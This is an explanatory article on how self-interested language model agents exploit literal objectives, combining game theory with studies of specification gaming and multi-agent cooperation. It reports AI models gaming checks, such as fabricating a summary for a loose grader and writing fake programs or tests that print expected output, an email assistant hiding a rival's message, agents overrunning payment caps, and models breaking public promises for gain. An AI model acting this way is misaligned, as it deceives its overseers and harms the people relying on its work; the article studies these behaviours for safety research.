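# Self-interested language model agents: how they exploit literal objectives and what incentive design changes

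## What it means for an agent to pursue its literal objective

Self-interested language model agents are AI systems that pursue an assigned goal, such as profit, a test score or the number of jobs finished, without regard for how others fare. They increasingly work alongside one another in the same company, in the same market or on the same computer. AI safety researchers have long recorded systems that do well on a goal as written but defeat its purpose. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers predictions about how several such systems will behave together.

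### Agents and their objectives

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent as running a loop in which it perceives its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the consequences, until it reaches the goal or uses up a budget. In a language model agent, the reasoning is done by a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. The model writes its next move as text, and the software around it turns the text into a command, an email or a payment. The agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

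The principal usually puts the objective in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts, often with a score such as a sales quota or a set of automatic tests for code. Developers also set objectives earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Habits from training can persist in later work without rewards.

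The literal objective is the goal exactly as stated or scored. The intended objective is what the principal wanted, including the limits they left unstated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this gap as the difference between "what we say" and "what we mean".

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when an agent scores well on its literal objective without achieving the intended one. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around sixty early examples. In one, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such results to the specification, since the learning algorithm worked as it should. They add that a better algorithm is more likely to find the loophole,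 so careful specification matters more as systems improve.

That diagnosis fits a robot arm, whose only information about the goal is its reward. A language model can usually infer much of what its principal wants from the prompt and the situation, but it may game the score anyway. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a folder of small tasks in which one task file was empty, and mentioned in the prompt that a script would check the answers loosely. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, opened the script, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of a nonexistent article.

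They define an action as gaming the specification if it scores highly but developers or users did not intend it. Every model they tested did this at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. They also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms, and the increase was much larger on coding tasks, which were also common in the training. They could not tell whether the models had learned particular tricks or a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

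The behaviour also turns up outside laboratories. *Your AIs don't do what you want* gathers more than three thousand cases from real use, a few of which cost thousands of dollars. (A collection like that cannot give a rate without a count of the tasks that went well.)

### The support-ticket case

Suppose an agent that answers support requests for a software company is told in its prompt that it earns a payment for each ticket it closes. The company wants customers' problems solved and uses closed tickets as a convenient measure of that. If the agent starts closing each ticket as soon as it has sent any reply, it is engaging in specification gaming, because it raises the number of closed tickets while leaving customers' problems unsolved.

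Suppose a manager writes "close every ticket that has been quiet for a week", and the agent does so, including some where the customer was waiting for an answer. This might also count as gaming under the definitions above, since neither mentions what the agent knew. The case is still worth separating, because the agent did what its principal asked and a better instruction would have prevented the harm. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues in effect tested for this by adding an explicit instruction against each exploit. In a setting where models could reach a sales quota only by logging invalid sales, the instruction brought the rate of invalid sales close to zero, so some of the original behaviour may have reflected doubt about the rules. The same kind of instruction made much less difference in coding problems where one test required a wrong answer, so unclear wording is unlikely to explain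 the behaviour that remained there.

An agent can also close a ticket by mistake, because it reads "I'll try that tonight" as confirmation that the problem has gone. This raises its count by one, but an agent that misreads messages will also leave finished tickets open. An agent that is gaming the count tends to err in the direction that raises its score. One of the eight settings uses this asymmetry. A customer-service bot must end every conversation with a link where the customer can rate it, and the measure is how much more often the bot omits the link for hostile customers than for friendly ones, so a bot that was merely forgetful would score about zero.

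Sometimes a model's written reasoning shows that it exploited the literal objective deliberately and didn't just misread an instruction. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI systems, describes GPT-5 mini failing to compile the database program SQLite. It read the test file to learn what the tests checked, then built a fake program that printed the expected output. GPT-5.2, stuck on a similar task, noted which test file the checking script used and wrote its own version that would pass.

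Finally, pursuing a literal objective can also be confused with pursuing a goal nobody gave. If the support agent neglected its tickets to copy itself to another server, its count would fall, so the literal objective would not explain its behavior. In a milder case, which *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls goal drift, a temporary subgoal or one agent's role in a team comes to dominate the overall task. For example, an agent assigned to verify answers keeps rejecting them until a run that would have succeeded fails. A support agent would show goal drift if it perfected the labels on its tickets while the queue grew.

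It is not always easy to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is pursuing its literal objective or a goal it was not assigned. Another of the eight settings measures whether an email assistant hides a message recommending a rival assistant. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues treat this as an attempt to get a high rating, but an unassigned goal of avoiding replacement would lead to the same behaviour.

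Intercom's support agent, Fin, is a close commercial counterpart to the ticket case. Intercom charges $0.99 for each "resolution", as Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more. A frustrated customer who gives up therefore counts as resolved, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human, in which case Intercom charges nothing. Because Intercom receives the money, any incentive to count generously is Intercom's, and it affects the model only if Intercom trains or prompts the model to increase the same count.

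### In what sense the agent is self-interested

A model has no use for money, and in most experiments its "payment" is a number that the prompt mentions or the experimenter records. Calling the agent self-interested means that its behaviour tracks its own number and disregards everyone else's. Researchers can test this by changing the number and checking whether the behaviour changes with it. The term need not imply that the agent wants anything, just as calling a company profit-maximising does not imply that the company has feelings.

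Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write self-interest as a weight α between 0 and 1:

agent's payoff = α × (its private payoff) + (1 − α) × (the team's shared payoff)

The weight α ranges from 0, where only the team's result counts, to 1, where the agent is purely self-interested. The designer can set this weight in the agent's payoff, but whether the model then acts accordingly has to be tested empirically.

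Self-interest, as used here, is also distinct from specification gaming. It concerns how an agent treats parties other than its principal, whereas an agent that games its specification works against the principal. For example, a purchasing agent that bargains hard gives no weight to the seller's profit, but it may be doing exactly what its principal intended.

### Do models maximise whatever number they see?

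People often fear that an AI system will try to increase any stated quantity without limit. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested for this in single agents in very simple simulated worlds. The study used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. At each step, the model saw the current state, the full history and its latest rewards, listed separately for each objective without a total. It answered with one or two whole numbers.

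In the first task, the model harvested potatoes from a stock that regrew faster the more it left in the ground. In the second, it had to keep an internal level, much like blood sugar, near a target while the level changed at random. Each unit consumed earned one point, but when the level was more than 10 from the target, the penalty was ten points per unit of deviation. The third task had two such levels. In the fourth, the model divided up to ten units per step between two stockpiles, with shrinking rewards for adding to either and a penalty for letting them grow unequal.

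Both models mostly handled the single level well, so they did not maximise everything. With two levels, they often began sensibly but then pushed one level far past its target. In the most extreme run shown, GPT-4o mini consumed more and more of one resource until, at step 99, it took 325 units and the level was 10,984 above its target of 100. Under the task's formulas, that step earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for exceeding the target.

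The stockpile task went wrong in a similar way. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put all ten into the first pile at every step. The piles finished at 1,076 and 154. Its last move gained less than one point for the harvest and lost 460 for the imbalance. Giving the model an explicit hint that balance is rewarded improved results but did not eliminate the problem.

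The failures in the potato harvest were milder. GPT-4o mini took too little and fell into a repeating cycle, while Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a plainer account of the same work by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that Claude 3.5 Haiku never depleted the stock completely, and that models that "flip" into runaway behaviour usually do not recover.

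Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that these failures resemble specification gaming but are not, because in these tasks the behaviour with the highest reward was also the desired behaviour. An agent that loses 110,000 points to gain 325 is pursuing its payoff very badly, so the failures do not prove that prompted models are inherently maximisers. At the support desk, the same behaviour would be a mistake, though an oddly systematic one. One explanation they offer is that the models had started to continue the pattern of their own earlier answers and had stopped responding to the state of the world. They did not run a version without reward figures, so the experiments cannot show that the figures caused the runaway behaviour. They also picked out failures by reading logs and report no overall failure rates, and both models they tested are far behind current ones.

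BioBlue gives a reason to watch agents for longer than a few steps, since many runs looked fine for tens of steps before problems appeared. It also casts some doubt on game theory's starting assumption that each player reliably chooses what raises its own payoff, so for language models that assumption has to be checked in each game.

### What changes with several agents

A goal that is harmless when one agent pursues it can cause damage when several do. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a company in which five service agents, including support, billing and retention, dealt in turn with the same customer. Each agent could issue compensation up to its own limit, and the company also capped the customer's total. The combined payments exceeded that cap in 47 of 60 runs, including runs with each of the ten models tested. Under stronger performance pressure, the agents paid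 out more and checked the payment history less often. They could have looked up that history, so part of the overspending was due to inattention rather than strategy. But even limits that seemed safe for each agent did not protect the company from their combined payments. Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow's controls without changing the model, and the total never exceeded the cap in 20 new runs with one model.

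In that company, the harm came from actions adding up. In other settings, each agent's best action depends on what the others do, and game theory helps describe these cases. Suppose two agents work on the support desk, each paid per closed ticket. Each can solve problems properly or rush, and when one rushes, its customers come back and take up the other's time. If both work properly, each closes 30 tickets a day. If only one rushes, it closes 40 and the other closes 10. If both rush, each closes 20.

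Those numbers are payoffs, the amounts an agent receives for each combination of everyone's actions. A strategy is an agent's choice of how to act, which may depend on what it knows. Rushing gives each agent a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both rush. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The example is also a social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by defecting (here, by rushing) yet all are worse off when all defect.

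Welfare, the sum of the agents' payoffs, falls from 60 to 40. Because this sum excludes the customers, two agents could raise it at the customers' expense, for instance by agreeing to split every complaint into three tickets. High welfare among agents therefore doesn't guarantee that any principal or bystander is better off.

A mechanism is the set of rules that turns agents' actions or reports into outcomes and payments. It is incentive compatible if honest or intended behaviour is each agent's best choice. "One payment per closed ticket" is a poor mechanism. Intercom's pricing includes the kind of small amendment that designers look for, in which the company deducts the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation for more help.

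## What game theory predicts when every agent maximises its own payoff

The two support agents that both rush are in a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known kind of social dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied such puzzles at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story that gave the dilemma its name. A prosecutor makes the same offer to two prisoners in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess. The same reasoning gives definite predictions for AI agents, provided that each one maximises only its own payoff.

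### Two agents on one codebase

Suppose two coding agents work on the same codebase, and each earns a payment for its output. An agent earns 6 per round if it works carefully and 8 if it works faster by skipping tests and cleanup, but skipping them reduces the other agent's payoff by 4. Each cell in the table lists agent A's payoff first, then agent B's.

| | B works carefully | B works quickly |
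|---|---|---|
| **A works carefully** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A works quickly** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B works carefully, A earns 8 by working quickly and 6 by working carefully. If B works quickly, A earns 4 by working quickly and 2 by working carefully. Quick work is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns more whatever the other agent does. The same holds for B, so both work quickly and earn 4 each. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Welfare is 8, but it would be 12 if both agents worked carefully. An agent that switches to quick work gains 2 and reduces the other agent's payoff by 4, so each switch lowers welfare by 2.

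For the argument to hold, each agent needs to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. It does not need to know the other agent's payoffs or whether that agent is rational. A promise to work carefully does not change the result, because the payoff for quick work is still 2 higher after the promise.

Letting one agent go first doesn't help. If B sees that A has worked carefully, B still gets 8 by working quickly and only 6 by working carefully. A foresees this, so A works quickly from the start. David Hume described the same problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Neither helps the other, because neither expects the favour to be returned, and both lose their harvests.

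*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, in which two firms deploy agents to build software together and each agent can contribute much, little or nothing. Its definition of a social dilemma also requires that switching to cooperation always raises total welfare, as it does in the coding game.

A modest change in the payoffs can produce a different game. Suppose a careful partner's tests catch some of the shoddy code, so that quick work beside a careful partner earns 5 instead of 8. The best reply to careful work is now careful work, which earns 6 rather than 5. The best reply to quick work is still quick work, which earns 4 rather than 2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together. Both agents working carefully is an equilibrium, and so is both working quickly. Which one they reach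 depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will be careful with probability q, careful work earns A 2 + 4q on average and quick work earns 4 + q, so careful work is better only if q is above two thirds. Two agents could therefore both prefer the careful outcome but still work quickly because each doubts that the other will be careful.

### Repetition and the threat of retaliation

Agents that will share the codebase again can respond to each other's past work. Suppose each agent works carefully until the other rushes once, then rushes in every later round. Whether this threat is enough to keep both careful depends on how much they value later rounds. Economists express this with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A payoff one round ahead counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds ahead counts δ² times as much, and so on.

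An agent that always works carefully with a careful partner gets

6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6/(1 − δ)

An agent that rushes gets 8 once and then 4 in every later round:

8 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 8 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

Careful work is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 6 ≥ 8 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (8 − 6)/(8 − 4) = 0.5

The numerator is what an agent gains by rushing once, and the denominator is the difference between its payoff from rushing beside a careful partner and its payoff from rushing beside a partner who also rushes.

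δ can also stand for the probability that the game goes on for another round. The mathematics is almost the same, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. That reading suits software agents better, since a prompted agent has no savings to invest, but its principal may end the project or replace its partner at any time. With a continuation probability of 0.5, the two agents can expect to work together for two rounds on average, so even a short relationship can support careful work.

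Repetition makes careful work possible but not certain. If each agent expects the other to rush in every round, rushing is still the best reply, however patient they are. Results that economists call folk theorems show that many patterns in between, with mutual cooperation in any given fraction of the rounds, can also be equilibria. Theory alone doesn't determine which one will occur. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that human players were more likely to cooperate when cooperation could be an equilibrium.

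The threat does not have to be permanent to deter rushing. Under tit for tat, an agent works carefully in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move. If an agent rushes once against tit for tat and then returns to careful work, it gets 8 and then 2 instead of 6 and 6. This is unprofitable if 2 ≤ 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5, which in this game is the same threshold as for the permanent threat.

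The two threats lead to different outcomes when one agent rushes by mistake. If both agents had threatened permanent retaliation, they earn 4 each per round from then on. Two tit-for-tat agents instead take turns punishing each other and average 5. Agents recover faster if both use a strategy called Pavlov. Under Pavlov, an agent works carefully if both made the same choice in the last round and quickly if they made different ones, so after a slip both rush for one round and then return to careful work. But this punishment is too short to deter deliberate rushing here. A rusher gains 2 now and loses only 2 in the next round, so rushing is still worthwhile if later payoffs count for less.

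No strategy is best against every partner. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which programs played the repeated game against each other, and tit for tat won both. In a similar tournament about twenty years later, it finished fourteenth out of fifty.

#### A known last round

All of this assumes that the agents never know when they are in the last round. Suppose they know there will be exactly ten rounds. In round ten, rushing can't affect any later round, so both rush. In round nine, both know they will rush in round ten whatever they do now, so working carefully would gain them nothing later, and both rush again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. It works even if the agents know only a maximum number of rounds, which matters for language model agents because they often run under a fixed budget of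 steps.

People seldom behave as backward induction predicts. In long games of fixed length, they play much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the last few rounds. One explanation is that backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on, and even a little doubt greatly changes the calculation.

For example, suppose A thinks there is a probability q that B plays tit for tat, and that B otherwise always rushes. A considers starting carefully, staying careful only if B was careful too, and rushing in round ten. This earns 9 × 6 + 8 = 62 against tit for tat, compared with 8 + 9 × 4 = 44 for rushing throughout. It earns 38 against a partner that always rushes, compared with 40. Starting carefully is therefore better if 18q > 2(1 − q), which means q must be above 1/10. In a game of n rounds the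 threshold is 1/n, so A needs less confidence that B plays tit for tat when the game is longer.

### A shared fishery

Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on the tragedy of the commons made the many-player version of the problem famous. In his example, each herder on a shared pasture keeps all the income from an extra cow, while all the herders share the damage to the grass.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a simulation for language model agents. In the fishery version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, they decide privately and at the same time how much to catch, then see each other's catches and can talk. The remaining fish double by the end of the month, up to the 100-tonne limit. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it collapses permanently.

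If each agent catches 10 tonnes, 50 remain, and these double to 100, so the agents can catch the same amount every month. If each took only 5 tonnes, 75 would remain, but the stock would still stop growing at 100. The agents would have given up 25 tonnes without increasing the next month's stock. The group therefore does best when each agent catches 10 tonnes a month.

An agent already taking 10 tonnes gains 1 tonne now if it takes an eleventh. If it leaves that tonne in the lake, the tonne becomes 2 next month, but the agent can expect only an equal fifth of this, or 0.4 tonnes. As long as the others don't react, it does better to take the fish. The group, like a single owner of the lake, would do better to leave it, since 2 tonnes next month beat 1 tonne now. With two agents the choice would be a tie, and each additional agent strengthens the incentive to take the extra tonne.

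Slight overfishing soon empties the fishery. If all five agents take 12 tonnes a month, 40 tonnes remain after the first catch and grow to 80. After the second catch, 20 remain and grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tonnes but catch only the last 40. Each agent has then caught 32 tonnes, compared with the 120 it would have caught in a year at 10 tonnes a month.

Repetition can help here too, but the agents must be more patient than in the coding game. An agent gains most from breaking the agreement by taking all 60 tonnes that the others leave behind, but it then gets nothing in any later month. Sticking to 10 tonnes a month is worth 10/(1 − δ), which is at least 60 only if δ is at least 5/6, or about 0.83. If the agents know when fishing will end, fish left in the lake in the final month are worthless to them, so backward induction threatens this agreement too.

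### Price competition

The same mathematics applies to sellers, although here defection benefits the buyers, who are outside the game. Suppose n sellers offer an identical product that costs each of them 4 per unit to supply. There are 100 buyers, each of whom will pay up to 10 for one unit and buys from the cheapest seller. If all the sellers charge 10, the total profit is 600, or 200 each if there are three sellers. But a seller that lowers its price to 9.90 wins every customer and makes 590, so the others have to follow. At any shared price above 4, some seller can gain by going slightly lower. At 4, no seller can gain by changing its price, because it would sell nothing at a higher price and make a loss at a lower one. If the sellers meet only once, the equilibrium price therefore equals cost, and profits are zero.

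If they meet repeatedly, they may be able to keep the price up. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derive the condition for this. Let π be the total profit at the high price. Each seller earns π/n per period as long as all of them keep to that price. A seller that undercuts the others by a tiny amount takes nearly all of π once. A price war then follows, in which everybody charges cost and earns nothing. Keeping to the high price is at least as good if

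(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, and so δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The total profit cancels out, so the condition depends on the number of sellers but not on the size of the market. With more sellers, each has a smaller share, so each gains more by taking the whole market and loses less when the high price collapses. If δ comes only from the interest rate between periods, the condition holds when that rate is at most 1/(n − 1).

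| Sellers | Each seller's profit per period at a price of 10 | Lowest δ that sustains it | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 3 | 200 | 0.667 | 50% |
| 8 | 75 | 0.875 | 14.3% |

With three sellers, 200/(1 − δ) must be at least 600, so δ must be at least 2/3. With eight sellers, 75/(1 − δ) must be at least 600, so δ must be at least 7/8. If δ is 0.8, three sellers can keep the price at 10 but eight cannot. Unequal shares also make collusion harder. If the smaller of two sellers has 20% of the market, it will collude only if δ is at least 0.8, compared with 0.5 when the shares are equal.

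How demanding these thresholds are depends on the length of a period, and software can change prices every day or every minute. At a yearly interest rate of 10%, the daily rate is about 0.03%, and under the formula more than three thousand sellers could sustain a high price. Impatience is therefore unlikely to keep prices down among fast automated sellers. Other obstacles matter more. The sellers have to settle on the same price without discussing it, which Ivaldi and colleagues expect to be harder in larger groups, and they have to notice when someone undercuts. New sellers may also enter the market and compete the profit away, which leaves less to lose from a price war. As in the coding game, "always charge cost" remains an equilibrium whatever the value of δ.

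In game theory, a seller that keeps its price at 10 is cooperating and one that undercuts is defecting. Counting only the sellers, welfare is 600 when they cooperate and 0 when they don't. But the gain comes from outsiders, as it did with the support agents who split complaints into extra tickets. In this case the outsiders are the buyers, who would otherwise have paid 4. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007), in a later version of the report, describe tacit collusion as raising profit "at the detriment of consumers". "Cooperative" therefore describes how agents treat the other players in the game, not whether their behaviour is good.

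### Paying for what is easy to measure

The coding game doesn't explain why anyone would pay more for quick work when they wanted careful work. A likely reason is that finished features are easy to count, while the state of the codebase is hard to measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed incentives in jobs like this, where only some parts can be measured. One of their examples is paying teachers based on test scores. This may make teachers work harder, but critics feared they would also neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

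In their main model, an agent divides its effort between several activities and cares only about the total. It will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and up to that point it will divide its effort however the principal likes. The principal can measure one activity but not another, and the job is worthless to the principal if the unmeasured activity gets no effort.

Suppose a coding agent will work for 8 hours even without a bonus, and the value of its work is the number of hours on new features multiplied by the number of hours on security checks. With flat pay, the principal can ask for 4 hours of each, and the value is 4 × 4 = 16. If the principal adds a bonus for features, however small, the agent earns the most by spending all its time on them, and the value falls to 8 × 0 = 0. A larger bonus may persuade the agent to work longer, but the value stays at zero. Holmstrom and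 Milgrom prove that in this model the best contract has no bonus at all, even if the agent doesn't mind risk.

That result is extreme because every hour spent on one activity comes straight out of the other. In a more general version, the agent still does some unmeasured work without being rewarded for it, but the trade-off between the activities can be weaker. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of measured work comes to

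bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the principal of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. With B₁ = 5, B₂ = 8 and d = 0.5, the best bonus is 1, compared with 5 if unmeasured work were unaffected. With d = 1 it is −3, so the principal should discourage measured work. If the two activities support each other, d is negative and the bonus should be larger than 5. The principal therefore has reason to find out what an agent would stop doing before rewarding it for more measured work.

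When the principal can separate the tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom find it best to give the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure ones to another. For coding agents, this might mean that one agent earns a bonus for writing features and another reviews them without a bonus.

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, reached the related conclusion that paying an agent for anything other than the principal's actual objective generally does not produce the best possible behaviour. How well such a payment can work depends on how the measure relates to the objective. For example, a count of passed tests may track code quality well on average but still be a poor basis for payment if the easiest way to raise the count adds no quality.

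With a single agent, the principal bears the loss from whatever the agent neglects. On a shared codebase, part of that loss falls on the other agents, as when a quick coder lowers its partner's payoff by 4. The multitask problem and the social dilemma can therefore both arise from paying an agent for only part of what it does.

### Why language models may behave differently

In a textbook game the payoffs are fixed. With a language model, a principal can write "8 for quick work" in the prompt, but the model may also respond to the rest of the text, such as whether it calls the other agent a colleague or a rival. A model that developers have trained to be considerate may act as though leaving a mess lowered its payoff. In the coding game, any such reduction above 2 makes careful work dominant, because quick work gains an agent 2 whatever its partner does. Careful behaviour would then be consistent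 with game theory, but the numbers in the table would not describe what the model was maximising. Researchers could explain away every failed prediction like this, so they need to vary the wording as well as the stated payoffs.

Hao and colleagues adapt the idea of equilibrium in a framework called LLM-Nash, where an agent's strategy is the prompt it chooses to guide its reasoning. A combination of prompts can be stable in this framework even when the resulting actions differ from the Nash equilibrium of the original game.

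Models also make mistakes, as the runaway consumption in BioBlue showed, and these should undermine some predictions more than others. An agent needs only two comparisons to see that quick work is dominant. Backward induction leads it to rush in round one of ten only if it follows ten steps and trusts its partner to follow them too. Agents that rely on threats of retaliation also have to remember earlier rounds and recognise a breach, and the calculation above shows how much damage a single slip can do.

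Mistakes can make agents look more selfish than they are. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models from 2024 or earlier, and most of them emptied the shared resource, often in the first month. Emptying the fishery gave each agent about 20 tonnes of fish, a sixth of what it would have caught in a year of sustainable fishing. The researchers attribute most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions. An agent that understood the game and cared only about its own total catch might well have held back, so a collapsed fishery is by itself weak evidence of self-interest.

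The standard analysis treats each agent's choice as independent, but many deployed agents will be copies of the same model. Suppose the two coders are copies with the same prompt and make the same choice with probability r. An agent that chooses careful work has an expected payoff of 6r + 2(1 − r), and one that chooses quick work has an expected payoff of 4r + 8(1 − r). By this calculation, careful work is better when r is above 0.75.

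Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an agent facing its own copy has good reason to cooperate. One side says the agent should choose the action associated with the best expected result. The other replies that the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. On this view, a rational agent should work quickly even against an exact replica, because quick work yields a payoff 2 higher whatever the copy does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both views still have committed supporters.

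How a given model reasons matters more than who is right for predicting what agents will do. Two copies that choose alike may both work carefully or just as easily both rush. In a market, copies of one model might also arrive at the same high price without communicating, which would remove one of the main obstacles to collusion.

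## Controlled games: do language models defect, and is the payoff the reason?

Researchers can test these predictions by fixing the payoffs of a game, giving models a short list of moves and recording what they choose. A purely self-interested agent should defect when defecting raises its own payoff. If the payoff is the same either way, the model's choice must have some cause other than self-interest.

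### Risk scenarios as two-player games

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such games for *GT-HarmBench* from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to pick out 604 risks in which several parties' choices affect one another, and to match each risk with the games that fitted it from a set of six two-player games. Each risk matched three games on average. GPT-5.1 then wrote a story for each match, with two actions per player and payoffs between −10 and 10, and graded the stories for realism and fit with the game. The benchmark consists of the 1,535 stories that passed.

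In one prisoner's dilemma, the defence minister of a mid-sized state decides whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

Each of fifteen models played against itself. It read the story without the numbers, first from one player's side and then from the other's, and its two answers together determined the outcome. The last column shows how often, on average, the models reached the outcome with the highest welfare, counting only the two players.

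| Game | What makes it hard | Scenarios | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting pays more whatever the other does | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, but the worst outcome is that neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperating pays most if both do it, but badly if only one does | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | The players must pick the same option without talking | 180 | 80% |
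| Battle of the sexes | The same, but each player prefers a different option | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict | Nothing: the same outcome is best for both | 28 | 100% |

The rate over all scenarios was 61%, but it varied widely between models. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the cooperative outcome 98% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 84%, GPT-5.2 59%, Gemini 3 Pro 9% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. All the models read the same stories, so the payoffs cannot explain these differences. Cobben and colleagues also found no clear relationship between cooperation and general capability.

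The stag hunt also tests whether payoffs drive the choices. Cooperation can be a self-interested agent's best reply there, but never in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so such an agent should cooperate more in the stag hunt. Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 did, cooperating 20% to 31% of the time in the stag hunt and 2% to 9% in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2 did the opposite, with 31% in the stag hunt and 59% in the prisoner's dilemma, and Claude Opus 4.5 also cooperated less in the stag hunt, at 70%. A model can therefore fail to reach the best outcome without being selfish. Perhaps defecting looks like betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma stories and like ordinary caution in the stag hunt stories.

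*The Multi-Agent Minefield*, a plainer account of an earlier version of the benchmark, describes the models' rate in the prisoner's dilemma (44% in that version) as comparable to the 40% to 60% of the time that humans cooperate. But the models' rate counts only cases where both sides cooperate. Two people who each cooperate half the time, independently of each other, would both cooperate in a quarter of their games.

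### Stories, numbers and added rules

The models became more selfish when they could see the payoffs. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the share of Nash equilibrium outcomes rose by 7.7 percentage points and the share of best outcomes fell by 10.6. The effect was concentrated in GPT-5 models and a few others, which lost 15 to 30 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas on average.

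The game is the same in all three versions, so most of these models can work out that defecting pays and often don't act on it when they read a story. One reason may be that the story brings in matters that the payoffs leave out, such as the people an autonomous weapon might kill. A bare table of payoffs also resembles a textbook exercise, in which defecting is the expected answer. Either way, a researcher who tests only the abstract game would overestimate how selfishly the same model behaves in a realistic scenario. (Prompts that directly tell a model to be selfish or prosocial are a stronger version of the same influence.)

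In the coordination game with visible payoffs, models picked matching options 85% of the time. Randomizing the order of the options lowered this by 10.5 percentage points, because some models had been choosing whichever option came first.

Cobben and colleagues then tried five mechanisms from economics on six models: messages before play, binding contracts, contracts with penalties, side payments, and a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. All five raised the share of best outcomes above the 62% baseline. The mediator raised it most, by 31 points, while contracts without penalties raised it by only 3.

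These mechanisms existed only as extra text in the prompt. No software enforced a contract or moved any money, so the results show how models respond to a description of an institution. The mediator's success is also ambiguous, because a model that tends to follow advice will do what a trusted adviser recommends even if it ignores the payoffs.

In Chicken, contracts and messages both backfired in a way that does look like self-interest. When the text led models to expect the other side to swerve, they often drove straight on, which is the best reply to a player who swerves. Because both sides reasoned this way, crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages.

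### Announcements and broken promises

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models would keep a public promise. In six games with three to five players, each player had announced a move, and the model then chose its real move in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly to their own advantage. In the games with only two possible moves, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by breaking their promises.

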